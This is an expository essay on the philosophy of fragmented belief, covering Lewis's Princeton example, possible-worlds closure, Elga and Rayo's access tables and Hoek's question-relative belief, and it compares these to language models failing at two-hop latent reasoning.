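# Fragmented Belief and the Failure to Combine Known Facts, in People and in Language Models

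## What is puzzling about knowing two facts and not putting them together?

To believe something, as philosophers use the word, is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the moment. People miss conclusions that their own beliefs plainly support, and they rely on a belief in one situation but overlook it in the next. This is puzzling if, as theories of belief commonly assume, everything a person believes at a given time forms one body of information that the person draws on for every task. In the early 1980s, the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed that these failures occur because a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, each of which is coherent and guides thought and action only in certain circumstances. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, sometimes fail in a way that looks similar, so the proposal may be useful for understanding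 them too.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, retells a story that a friend from graduate school told him as true. The friend was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out. Unable to keep watching, the friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and flipped the switch on the computer. Nothing happened. The friend already knew that the house had no power and that the computer ran on the house's power, which together imply that the computer wouldn't turn on. The friend learned nothing new about electricity when it didn't, and the natural reaction to such a mistake is embarrassment.

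Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, deliberately produced a similar failure in language models. They made up several hundred married couples, gave each spouse a birthplace, and trained four models on these facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The trained models could answer separate questions about whom Russ married and where Hay was born. But for couples whose combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") the researchers had left out of the training, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They usually answered correctly when they could work step by step.

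### How a language model comes to have a fact

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training text well. The model stores everything it keeps from training in those weights, with no separate list of facts that someone could read. Fine-tuning, a further round of training after the main one, added the facts about Russ and Hay.

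The prompt is the text that a user gives the model on a particular occasion, and it does not change the weights. A model can therefore draw a fact from either its weights or the prompt. A model that fails to combine two facts from its weights may combine them when both are in the prompt.

The model produces each small piece of its answer by passing the text through a stack of layers, always in the same order. Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the Russ experiment, has 32 layers. Their order matters for questions like the one about Russ's spouse, which researchers call two-hop questions because answering them requires joining two facts through an entity that the question does not name. This is called the bridge entity, and here it is Hay. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes a single fact as r(e) = e′, where the relation r leads from entity e to entity e′. The two-hop answer is then r₂(r₁(e)),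 where e is Russ, r₁ leads from a person to their spouse, and r₂ leads from a person to their birthplace.

To work this out in one pass, the model has to get from Russ to Hay in its earlier layers, so that later layers can get from Hay to Showing. If Hay's birthplace is encoded only in layers that are too early, the model identifies Hay after it has already passed them. Storage order doesn't fully explain the failure, since the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order. A chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, avoids the ordering problem. Once the model has written "Hay", the word becomes part of its input, and the model can start looking for the birthplace from the first layer again.

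Models can answer some two-hop questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on facts learned in their main training, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of the two-hop questions right with no written reasoning, while the much older GPT-4 got 9.7 percent. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that models in a controlled setting lost the ability to answer such questions during training while they still recalled both facts.

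### Four failures that look alike

Ignorance doesn't explain why Egan's friend and the models missed their conclusions. Someone who flips the switch on a dead computer might not know that computers need electricity, but Egan's friend would have answered "Yeah, duh" if asked whether the computer needs power. The models answered the separate questions about Russ and Hay perfectly.

Failing to recall a fact is different from lacking it. Egan imagines Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes. Both questions require the same piece of information, and neither requires reasoning. She has the name stored, but only the second question brings it to mind.

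A chess player can blunder even with all the relevant facts in plain view. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes making a move that lets the opponent give checkmate two moves later. A friend could explain that the bishop goes there, that you then have to do one of two things, and that you lose either way. The explanation would tell Schwarz nothing new, since Schwarz knew how the bishop moves and could see where it stood, but had not put these facts together. This is a deductive failure, in which a thinker does not believe a conclusion that follows from things they do believe.

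People also hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and act on different ones in different situations. Lewis reported doing this with his own beliefs about the direction of a street and a railway in Princeton. A person in this position may not have forgotten or overlooked anything, but has to give up at least one of the beliefs.

We can roughly tell these cases apart by what would fix them. An ignorant person needs new information, Lucille needs only a reminder, the chess player needs time to think, and the person with contradictory beliefs needs to change his or her mind. The test doesn't sort every case cleanly. Egan's friend may have had both facts in mind and drawn no conclusion, or the fact about the computer may never have come to mind. The same uncertainty applies to the models. The question "In which city was Hay born?" contains the name Hay, but the question about Russ's spouse doesn't.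 A model that answers the question about Russ's spouse incorrectly may have retrieved both facts and failed to combine them, or it may have failed to retrieve Hay's birthplace without the name as a cue.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

These failures are puzzling because one of the standard theories of belief rules most of them out. Otherwise, they might look like ordinary human or mechanical weaknesses that need no philosophical explanation.

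The theory starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A person who has no idea whether it is raining in Lima leaves open some worlds where it is and some where it isn't. When they learn the answer, they rule out the worlds that don't fit it. The theory defines a person's belief state as the set of worlds they haven't ruled out. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* presents Stalnaker's 1984 definition, a person believes something when it is true in every remaining world.

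A belief state B is a set of worlds, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. Someone believes p when every world in B is also in p, written B ⊆ p.

- Suppose p entails q. Then there is no world where p is true and q false, so p ⊆ q. If B ⊆ p, it follows that B ⊆ q. Whoever believes p believes q.
- Suppose that p and q entail r only when taken together. Someone who believes both has a B that lies inside p and inside q, and so inside their overlap. The overlap lies inside r. So this person believes r.
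- A necessary truth, such as a theorem of arithmetic, is true in every world there is. Every B lies inside the set of all worlds. So everyone believes every necessary truth.
- No world makes both p and not-p true. Someone who believes both can have no worlds left in B, and an empty set lies inside every proposition. So this person believes everything whatsoever.

The first two lines state closure under entailment, the principle that whoever believes something believes everything that follows from it. The second line applies to the power cut. Let p be that the house has no power, and q that the computer won't start without power. Once the friend believes both, B contains no world in which the computer starts. The friend therefore already believes that the computer won't start, with no separate step of combining the two facts that could have failed.

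Maps behave like this, which helps explain the picture's appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that moving a mountain north on a map immediately changes both its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk from it to the oasis. Much of what people believe does seem to update this easily, but the problem with the theory is that it implies all of it does.

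Closure conflicts with the fact that people miss consequences of their beliefs, and philosophers call this conflict the problem of deduction. The problem of logical omniscience concerns necessary truths, because the theory implies that every believer knows all of mathematics. Stanley points out in *“Assertion” and Intentionality* that all mathematical truths are true in every world, so on this theory there is only one mathematical truth, and we all know it because we all know that 0 = 0.

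Some apparent counterexamples involve only ignorance about words, which possible worlds can represent. Schwarz gives the case of someone walking around in a T-shirt who doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. This person may be sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and just not know how the Fahrenheit scale works. But ignorance about words can't account for the lost chess game, because the player understood every word of the explanation before hearing it.

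### Belief as a disposition to act

Stalnaker kept this definition despite its consequences because of an account of what beliefs are for. On that account, which Stanley sets out, to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. The possibilities a person allowed for and those they ruled out then explain the person's action, however the brain encodes them. A set of worlds represents only these possibilities, so it seems to be the right way to describe a belief, and anyone who wants a finer description must explain what the extra detail does.

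Belief can be understood as a disposition without accepting possible worlds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to look in the fridge when wanting a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, say that there is beer if anyone asks, and feel surprised to find none. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two standard objections. First, what a belief leads people to do depends on what else they believe and want. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Second, some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all, like the private opinion of a Muscovite in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong. Many who favour the approach now reply by including other beliefs and desires in the description, and by counting dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. Even with these changes,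 the link between belief and action is close enough to challenge the idea that a person has one coherent set of beliefs.

No such set of worlds explains everything Egan's friend does. If the computer is dead in every world in the set, the friend, who wants to read email, should stay on the sofa. If the computer works in enough of the worlds, the trip upstairs makes sense, but the forehead-slapping doesn't, and neither does the friend's readiness to explain to anyone who asks that computers need electricity. The trained models raise the same problem, if it makes sense to credit them with beliefs at all. If a model has a single coherent body of information that includes the facts about Russ and Hay, it should answer "Showing" immediately. If that body of information lacks either fact, the model's correct step-by-step answer is unexplained.

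A defender of the view that each person has a single set of beliefs could explain the trip upstairs as a habit that the friend's beliefs did not control. Egan correctly replies that the trip was deliberate and aimed at a goal, but absent-minded people also pursue goals, so a critic might reasonably remain unconvinced. Lucille's case is harder to dismiss. She sincerely answers "I don't know" to one question and "Yes, of course" to another about the same fact, and it would be arbitrary to count only one answer as expressing what she believes. Degrees of confidence don't explain her answers either. If she is confident that the name is Gretl, she should have answered the open question, and if she isn't, she should have hesitated over the yes-or-no question.

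Giving up closure does not help here either. Suppose we drop possible worlds and represent Lucille's beliefs as a list of sentences, which need not be consistent or include everything that follows from it. The sentence about Gretl is either on the list or not, and either way we get one of her answers wrong. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, raise the same dilemma with a man who can give his neighbour's apartment number when told her name but cannot give her name when told the number. The trouble comes from using a single set of beliefs to explain everything a person does. It cannot come from requiring people to believe all the consequences of their beliefs, because these cases involve no inference.

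## How could one mind hold beliefs apart?

The alternative is to describe one person with several sets of beliefs. Lewis did this in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) with his own mistaken beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, because a street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railway within 20 degrees of north-south must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

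Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him which way is north while he is walking along Nassau Street, he points at a right angle to the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he gets between the street and the tracks by walking at right angles to them, as anyone would between parallel lines. He relies on a picture of the town in which both lines run east-west when he is on the street, and on one in which both run north-south when he is on the train.

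Each picture is coherent. Nothing he does suggests a further picture in which Princeton has an impossible geometry. He doesn't choose directions at random or start reading about exotic geometries, and it is hard to say what acting on such a picture would involve. So Egan thinks it doesn't help to attribute to him a single set of beliefs that contains contradictions.

Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained his belief that the two were parallel. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and they never all guided him at once. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of a person who steers by an atlas, turning to one map or another, rather than by a single map.

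### Why absurdities don't follow

Lewis introduced fragments to deal with a problem in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose someone believes both that the street runs east-west and that it doesn't. The first belief implies that either the street runs east-west or Princeton is in Peru. Combined with the second belief, this implies that Princeton is in Peru. Lewis's three beliefs contradicted one another, yet he didn't believe that Princeton was in Peru.

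Relevance logicians respond by rejecting certain steps of classical logic, including the last step of that argument. Lewis kept the logic and denied that the premises were ever combined. On his account, something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of his three beliefs passes this test, but their conjunction doesn't, because no fragment contained or implied all three. He therefore had no contradictory belief from which the absurdities could follow.

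Lewis had a good argument that whether an inference fails depends on mixing fragments, not on relevance. Going from two statements to their conjunction is as relevant as an inference can be, but it fails when the statements come from different fragments. An inference from a single premise can't mix fragments, however irrelevant its conclusion. Lewis meant this to apply to any body of information that contains inconsistencies, such as an encyclopedia, a data bank or a work of fiction. He was also inclined to think that every classically valid inference holds within a fragment, but he admitted that this would take "some strenuous defending" and did not defend it there.

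### Two belief states at once

Lewis left open whether fragments stay separate because of how beliefs are stored or because of how they are used. Stalnaker (1984), in *The Problem of Deduction*, a chapter of his book *Inquiry*, explained the separation through behaviour. A person can be disposed to talk a lot among friends and very little at work, and has both dispositions all day. Stalnaker held that if beliefs are dispositions to act, one agent can likewise be in two stable belief states at the same time, each guiding behaviour in different kinds of situations.

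So Lewis, sitting at home, was already disposed to point one way if asked on the street and another if asked on the train. He did not have to forget anything or change his mind on the way to the station. Each action can be rational given the belief state that guides it, even though no single coherent state would make both rational.

Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, gives three conditions for when behaviour justifies crediting someone with two belief states. In some situations, the best explanation of what the person does must be that they take a proposition p to be true. In others, it must be that they don't. And a change of mind must not account for the difference. It isn't enough that the brain stores the relevant beliefs in different places.

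Schwarz adds that a simpler interpretation is usually better. If someone claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak, we would sooner suspect that they have an odd idea of what "vegetarian" means than that they have two belief states. A better candidate for having two belief states is a split-brain patient, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Such a patient may point correctly to an object when asked to, while sincerely saying that they have no idea where it is.

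Egan's friend also seems to meet the conditions, since the trip upstairs and the forehead-slapping require different beliefs, and nothing happened in between to change the friend's view of what computers need. Schwarz would still count such cases as exceptional, and finds the idea that people are fragmented every time they work something out incredible, because virtually every mathematical belief would then need its own fragment.

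Egan points out that a full description of a person's beliefs has to include when each belief state guides behaviour, as well as which states the person has. Someone who uses the east-west map on the train and the north-south map on the street has the same two maps as Lewis but gets lost in different places. Elga and Rayo propose access tables to record when each state guides behaviour. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that calling a fragment "active" only restates that it is guiding behaviour.

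### A worked example with four worlds

Possible worlds make it easy to see how two fragments can together support a conclusion that neither contains. In the power cut example, let p be that the house has no power and, this time, q be that the computer won't start. Each can be true or false, so there are four kinds of world, and we can treat each kind as a single world.

| World | Is the power off (p)? | Does the computer fail to start (q)? | What is going on |
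|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | an ordinary power cut |
| w₂ | yes | no | the computer has some other source of power |
| w₃ | no | yes | the computer is broken |
| w₄ | no | no | an ordinary evening |

One fragment, A, contains only p. It leaves open the worlds where the power is off, so A = {w₁, w₂}. The other fragment, B, contains only "if p then q", which is true in every world except w₂, so B = {w₁, w₃, w₄}.

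Fragment A doesn't contain the belief that q, because A includes w₂, where the computer starts. Neither does B, because it includes w₄, where the computer also starts. But A ∩ B = {w₁}, and the computer doesn't start in w₁, so the friend believes q after putting the two fragments together.

Adding beliefs shrinks the set of possible worlds, so pooling two fragments means keeping only the worlds that both leave open. When Lewis called his fragments overlapping, he meant that they shared the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Their sets of worlds didn't overlap, since no world has the street running both east-west and north-south.

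The friend can fail at the step of merging A and B, a step that doesn't exist if all of the friend's beliefs form a single set. Merging them requires no new evidence, which fits the friend's embarrassment at having "already known".

How the two fragments came to differ also matters. In one version of the story that Egan considers, the friend used the news of the power cut to update the fragment about the television, but not the fragment that held what the friend knew about the computer. Egan argues that such partial updating must be common, because if every new piece of information went into every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be a mystery how anyone came to have fragmented beliefs.

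### Which principles survive

What a fragmented person believes overall depends heavily on what we count as a belief. Lewis counted whatever holds in at least one fragment, but he accepted that other ways of counting are legitimate. We could instead count only what holds in every fragment, or whatever follows from all the fragments taken together.

| What we count as a belief | The power cut | Princeton |
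|---|---|---|
| Whatever holds in at least one fragment | p, and "if p then q", but not q | each of the three beliefs, but not their conjunction |
| Only what holds in every fragment | nothing that rules out any of the four worlds | that the two lines are parallel, but neither direction |
| Whatever follows from all fragments together | p, "if p then q", and q | everything whatsoever |

Requiring all the fragments to agree rules out too many beliefs, including the friend's belief that the power is off. Pooling the fragments brings back the original problem, because the friend again counts as believing q, and Lewis as believing every absurdity. Only the first way of counting matches what we would ordinarily say about either of them.

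On that way of counting, each fragment is still closed under entailment, because it is a set of worlds. A fragmented person therefore believes everything that follows from any single belief of theirs, including each part of any conjunction they believe.

If beliefs are fragmented, someone can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", because the two beliefs may sit in different fragments. For the same reason, they can believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. They can even believe p and believe not-p, though no coherent fragment can contain "p and not-p".

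The fragmentation account departs from the standard theory only by allowing people to miss consequences that need premises from different fragments. Every fragment still contains every necessary truth, so the believers Lewis and Stalnaker describe know all of mathematics. Schwarz notes that Stalnaker had to add a separate explanation for mathematical ignorance.

### What happens when fragments disagree

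A and B were easy to merge because they were compatible. In real life, the fragment that sent Egan's friend upstairs probably also contained not-p, since people normally take it for granted that their house has power. Adding not-p to B shrinks it to {w₃, w₄}, which has no world in common with A.

Keeping only the shared worlds would leave the friend with the empty set, and so with the belief that everything is true. That belief can't guide action, so the friend has to give something up. Dropping not-p takes B back to {w₁, w₃, w₄}, and the merged state is {w₁} as before. Dropping p instead leaves {w₃, w₄}, so the friend thinks the power is on and has no view about whether the computer works. Both results are consistent, but the evidence favours the first, since the television has just gone dark in a thunderstorm. Merging conflicting fragments therefore requires judging which belief has better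 support, which can't be done by intersecting the sets.

After Lewis noticed the conflict, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest, which is 45 degrees from each of the directions he had believed in and well outside his 20-degree margin. He could have restored consistency by dropping any one of his three beliefs, but he kept only the belief that the lines were parallel and adopted a direction that neither fragment had contained. Lewis says this happened as soon as the fragmentation was healed, but pooling what he already believed could not have produced the new direction. Presumably he drew on something else he knew about the town, or gave some weight to each of his old beliefs about direction and settled on a direction between them.

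Egan regards this kind of repair as largely unexplored. Philosophers have detailed theories of how a single coherent belief state should change in response to evidence, but those theories do not obviously apply here. It seems sensible to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the weaker one. Egan offers no general rule, though it is plainly not sensible to infer everything from the contradiction. Repairs can also be incomplete, since someone who stops believing p may keep conclusions they drew from it.

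### Would a more powerful mind be better off unified?

So far, fragmentation looks like an excusable defect, because people can't attend to everything they know. To use Egan's example, it helps a driver in Baltimore to have the layout of Baltimore in mind and not that of New Brunswick. In an earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argued that even a mind with unlimited processing power might have reason to stay fragmented.

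His argument concerns how beliefs arise. Suppose perception sometimes goes wrong, and produces beliefs immediately, before the thinker can check them against anything else. A straight stick, for example, looks bent when it stands in water. If the thinker has a single coherent set of beliefs, the thinker must add the belief that the stick is bent and drop the belief that it is straight. The thinker then relies on the mistake in everything it does, and may have lost the information that would have exposed it. Extra processing power would only let the thinker draw more conclusions from the mistake.

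A fragmented thinker can do better, because the belief that the stick is bent enters one fragment, where it affects some behaviour, while another fragment keeps the belief that the stick is straight. Egan describes this as a kind of quarantine, which stops an unreliable belief from spreading by inference and limits how much behaviour it can misdirect. Having only well-supported beliefs would be better still, but this thinker can't manage that, so the realistic choice is between a single state that is wrong throughout and a divided state that is partly right.

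The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends heavily on the assumption about immediate belief. A mind could instead treat what it sees as evidence. When a stick in water looks bent, such a mind believes that the stick looks bent, compares that with what it knows about water and light, and concludes that the stick is straight. These beliefs are coherent, and with unlimited processing power the comparison is no burden. Egan's argument identifies no benefit that this mind would get from being fragmented. The 2008 paper rightly concludes only that fragmentation would be better than unity for minds built in certain ways, and that there are reasons to think some human belief-forming mechanisms work in one of those ways.

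Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what others tell them, even when they know it is false, because their existing beliefs don't at first affect whether they form a new one. If that is right, Egan's assumption holds for conversation as well as perception, and quarantine would be useful to almost everyone.

Perception itself is more doubtful. Quilty-Dunn explains in *Believing in Perceiving* that philosophers have mostly abandoned the old theory that perceiving something includes believing it, partly because people can see an illusion while knowing it is one. Someone who knows that straight sticks look bent in water seems to see a bent stick while believing it is straight. A defender of fragmentation could reply that this person holds both beliefs, in different fragments, but that reply assumes fragmentation and so can't also be evidence for it. By Schwarz's conditions,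 the belief that the stick is bent would have to show up in something the person does, and people who know about the illusion don't try to straighten the stick. The best cases for Egan would be ones where people act deliberately on what they see despite knowing better.

Even in a mind that fragmentation could help, the divisions have to fall in the right places. Quarantine helps when it keeps beliefs from an unreliable source apart from better-supported ones. Lewis's fragments don't seem to have done that, and the friend's only led to a pointless trip upstairs. Lucille can recognise Gretl's name but can't recall it, and that failure doesn't protect her from any error. Egan's argument shows that a perfectly unified mind isn't always best, but it gives us little reason to be pleased with the fragments we actually have.

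Egan also offers a case that doesn't depend on faulty perception. Suppose a philosophy class convinces you that no one has free will. You may find it impossible to make decisions while holding that in mind, so perhaps it is reasonable to believe it in the seminar room and believe the opposite everywhere else. This reason for holding beliefs apart could apply to more kinds of minds, but it isn't clear that it requires two beliefs. Stalnaker distinguishes belief from a broader attitude he calls acceptance, which also includes assuming, supposing and presuming. A student could believe that no one has free will and merely assume otherwise when making decisions.

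## How can what someone knows depend on the task or the question?

In the early 1980s, before anyone could search for phone numbers online, computer hackers prized reverse phone books. These listed the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but sorted them by number. A hacker who wanted to swindle the person at a certain number could look up the person's name and use it on a call to win their trust. Finding the name in an ordinary phone book could mean reading hundreds of pages. Elga and Rayo use the two books to show that the same information can be useful for different things, depending on how people can get at it. To predict what people will do, we need to know what information they have and which tasks make it accessible, meaning immediately available.

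Jack remembers his neighbour in roughly the way an ordinary phone book lists people, by name. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. If you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name, though he insists that he knows it. He could address a letter to her, but he couldn't greet her by name at her door.

### Jack's access table

Each row of an access table pairs an elicitation condition with the information that a person can use immediately in that condition. An elicitation condition is a kind of situation in which the person has to choose what to do or say.

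| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use at once |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment number | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

Jack's full table would have many more rows. Each row does the job that a single set of beliefs does in the standard theory. We find the row for Jack's present situation, and predict that he will do whatever would best satisfy his desires given the information in that row. That information can be false. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo use the term "choice conditions", put degrees of confidence in the rows, and add an account of reasoning.

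A table doesn't specify how the mind stores the information in it. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Rohit Parikh. Some people who order books care only that the book ships quickly, not whether the seller had a copy in a warehouse or printed one on demand. Similarly, a row can include something a person works out on the spot, as long as it takes no noticeable time. Elga and Rayo also imagine using tables to compare the drinkers in a bar full of alien species, whose minds might work in completely different ways. Leaving out how the mind works makes the tables widely applicable, but it also means that Jack's table doesn't explain why his memory works better in one direction than in the other.

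The same approach gives an account of how people solve certain puzzles, such as finding an English word that ends in "mt". Many people get stuck on this one, although they have been able to spell "dreamt" since childhood. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might well have thought they knew that already. So they had enough information to solve the puzzle before they heard it, but solving it still wasn't trivial.

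Elga and Rayo argue that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. Before the puzzle is solved, the fact about "dreamt" is in the row for being asked to spell the word, but the row for being asked to find a word ending in "mt" is empty. Afterwards, the fact is in both rows. Some philosophers would say that the solver has also learned something new, but Elga and Rayo doubt this. Schwarz similarly describes such failures as trouble retrieving information in the format that a task requires. The memory may be badly indexed for the task, or converting it to the required format may be too hard. Most of us can easily give the last letters of a word, but have no good way to find a word from its last letters.

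### The two witnesses

Jack and the puzzle solver each lack access to something in one row of their tables. Access tables can also describe people whose rows contradict each other. Elga and Rayo imagine a crime witness who, whenever the police show her a lineup, confidently picks a man with a thin, bearded face. When she works with a sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a picture of a fat, beardless face.

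Suppose she is sitting at home and not thinking about the crime. She already has both dispositions, so a description of her state of mind should account for both. If we say she believes that the perpetrator had a beard, we wrongly predict that she will sketch bearded men. If we say she believes that he didn't have one, we wrongly predict that she will pick beardless men out of lineups. She isn't unsure either, because an unsure witness would hesitate, express doubts or refuse to commit herself, and she does none of those things.

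Saying that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, or that she is confused about it, doesn't capture how what she does depends on the task. Elga and Rayo show this by introducing a second witness with the opposite pattern, who picks beardless men out of lineups but produces sketches of bearded ones. Both descriptions fit him as well as they fit her, even though the two witnesses would do different things in every lineup and every session with the artist.

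| Elicitation condition | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the perpetrator out of a lineup | He had a beard | He had no beard |
| Helping to draw the perpetrator | He had no beard | He had a beard |

The columns contain the same two pieces of information and differ only in which condition each piece is paired with. Elga and Rayo call this pairing indexing. The argument has the same structure as Egan's comparison between Lewis and someone who uses the same two maps of Princeton in the opposite places.

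The argument doesn't show that "believes both" is false of either witness. Someone could accept that description and leave the rest to psychology, which might explain how faces and drawings call up different memories. Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions would then reappear in the psychological explanation, and argue more generally that no adequate theory can do without them.

### Can a theory of the mind avoid conditions?

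For this argument, Elga and Rayo return to Jack and imagine giving him two exams, each with a single blank to fill in.

- The name of the person in apartment ___ is Beatrice Ogden.
- The name of the person in apartment 23-H is ___.

Jack passes the exam that asks for the apartment and fails the one that asks for the name. The correct answers complete the same sentence on both exams, so a single list of his beliefs gets one result wrong, as it did with Lucille. We could repair the list by saying that Jack believes the sentence relative to one exam and not the other, but that is already a form of indexing.

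Another fix is to treat belief as unstable, so that Jack acquires a belief about who lives in 23-H only when he reads the question about the apartment. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack beforehand let him answer so quickly. If nothing about his state of mind explains it, then a person's state of mind doesn't include his memories, which seems wrong. Jack and a stranger who has never heard of Beatrice would then be in the same state until someone asked them about her.

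A defender of unstable belief can avoid this result by counting memories as part of the mind but not as beliefs. On this view, Jack had the memory all along, and it becomes a belief when he recalls it. This is a reasonable way to use the word "belief". But to predict Jack's exam results, the theory still has to specify which memories he can recall in which conditions, so it indexes his memories instead of his beliefs.

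Many philosophers would instead appeal to modes of presentation, which are different ways of thinking about the same thing. Jack might grasp a single fact in two ways, as a fact about where Beatrice lives and as a fact about who lives in 23-H, and believe it only in the first way. Elga and Rayo regard this as indexing too, because it pairs a fact with something that determines when the person can use it. Here the index is part of what Jack believes rather than part of his relation to it, but they don't think this difference matters. A way of thinking about a fact is not the same as a situation that brings it to mind, but a theory that predicts Jack's results must still link the two by specifying which way of thinking each exam calls for.

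Elga and Rayo's argument succeeds partly because they count so much as indexing. Any theory that specifies when a person recalls something qualifies, including theories whose defenders see no need for fragments. The argument gives good reason to include conditions somewhere in an account of the mind, but it doesn't establish that belief itself is relative to them. In ordinary speech, we usually ascribe beliefs without mentioning any conditions.

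### From a table to an ordinary belief

We would normally just say that Jack knows where Beatrice lives. One way to connect such remarks to his table is to say that a person believes p if at least one row of their table contains p. This is Lewis's way of counting beliefs, with rows in place of fragments. Elga and Rayo call it "row belief" and find it tempting, but reject it.

One of their own cases shows why it is too generous. D.F., a patient with visual agnosia, could see but could not make out shapes. When researchers showed her a slot, she was very poor at describing or demonstrating its angle. But when they asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card to the correct angle as she reached out and made no errors. She also adjusted the gap between her finger and thumb to fit blocks whose width she couldn't report.

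If the slot is diagonal, D.F.'s table contains that information in the row for posting a card but not in the row for turning a card to match the slot from where she sits. By the row test, she believes that the slot is diagonal, but it would be odd to say so because she can't report the slot's angle and seems quite unaware of it.

Elga and Rayo prefer a test based on Schwitzgebel's view of belief, which treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, including those that "ordinary people would regard as characteristic" of someone with that belief. It is appropriate to say that someone believes p if their table predicts enough of the cluster. Someone who believes that a slot is diagonal would normally say so, draw it that way, notice if it changed, and turn a card to match it. D.F.'s table predicts very little of this. Jack's table predicts much more of what we expect from someone who believes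 that Beatrice lives in 23-H, because he can say where she lives and send her a letter, even though he gets stuck when he starts from the apartment.

No fixed number of dispositions counts as enough, so this test leaves many cases open. Elga and Rayo offer it only as a rule of thumb, because they think the relation between tables and ordinary beliefs is too messy for a simple principle. The vagueness has an advantage, since some people are hard to describe.

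Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, who has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for racial equality compelling, and often argues for it sincerely. But most of her spontaneous reactions are racist, and when she helps to hire an office manager, the black applicants never strike her as the most capable, even if they are. Schwitzgebel calls her attitude in-between belief, and argues that it doesn't reduce to belief, disbelief or any other familiar category. By the row test, Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they aren't. By Elga and Rayo's preferred test, her table predicts a large part of each cluster but perhaps not enough of either, which seems to describe her more accurately.

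The term "in-between belief" has the same limitation as "believes both", because it would apply equally to someone who argued sincerely against racial equality but showed no prejudice in any hiring decision or unguarded moment. A black applicant would have good reason to prefer that person on the hiring committee. Schwitzgebel can distinguish the two people by listing what each is disposed to do, but a list of dispositions sorted by situation looks a lot like an access table. Egan wonders how different the two approaches are and leaves the question open.

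Elga and Rayo accept that their tables don't settle which of Juliet's responses are rational. The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes a traveller who has left her wallet at home and asks a friend for a loan. When the friend hands over the money, the traveller reaches for her wallet to put it away. Asking for the loan was a rational response to her evidence, and reaching for the wallet was not. A table could give her one row for each action, but it wouldn't show which row was the rational one.

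### Belief as an answer to a question

Elga and Rayo allow almost any kind of situation as a condition, as long as the resulting table is reasonably systematic. Yalcin and the philosopher Daniel Hoek have a more specific view, that people believe things only as answers to questions, so what someone believes depends on the question at issue.

Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, turns the "mt" puzzle into a story about Tom, a traveller. A sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in "mt", and he gives up. That night he writes home that he never dreamt that sphinxes were real, and then notices that "dreamt" ends in "mt".

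On Hoek's account, Tom faced two questions that day. He could not answer the sphinx's question of which English words end in "mt", but he could answer the question of how to spell "dreamt" when he wrote the letter. We mark the difference in speech by what we stress. While Tom is stuck, it sounds true to say he knows that "dreamt" ends in *"mt"*, but false to say he knows that *"dreamt"* ends in "mt", because the second stress suggests that he could produce the word.

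Hoek models a question as a partition of the possible worlds into groups, called cells, so that every world is in exactly one cell. Each cell is a complete answer to the question. The question of how to spell "dreamt" has a cell for every possible spelling, and the sphinx's question has a cell for every possible list of words ending in "mt". A set of cells is also an answer, though it may be partial. A belief is then a pair ⟨Q, A⟩, where Q is a question and A is an answer to it. Tom can believe, in answer to the spelling question, that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but lack the belief that answers the sphinx's question, even though the two beliefs are true in exactly the same worlds.

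Stalnaker considered a model like this in 1991 and set it aside. He thought it might suit people who staff information booths, but he didn't see how to extend it from answering questions to acting in general. Hoek extends it by treating choices as raising questions. A choice raises a question if a complete answer to it would settle how well each option would turn out. If you are choosing a wine to go with a dinner and only the match matters, your choice raises the question of what is for dinner.

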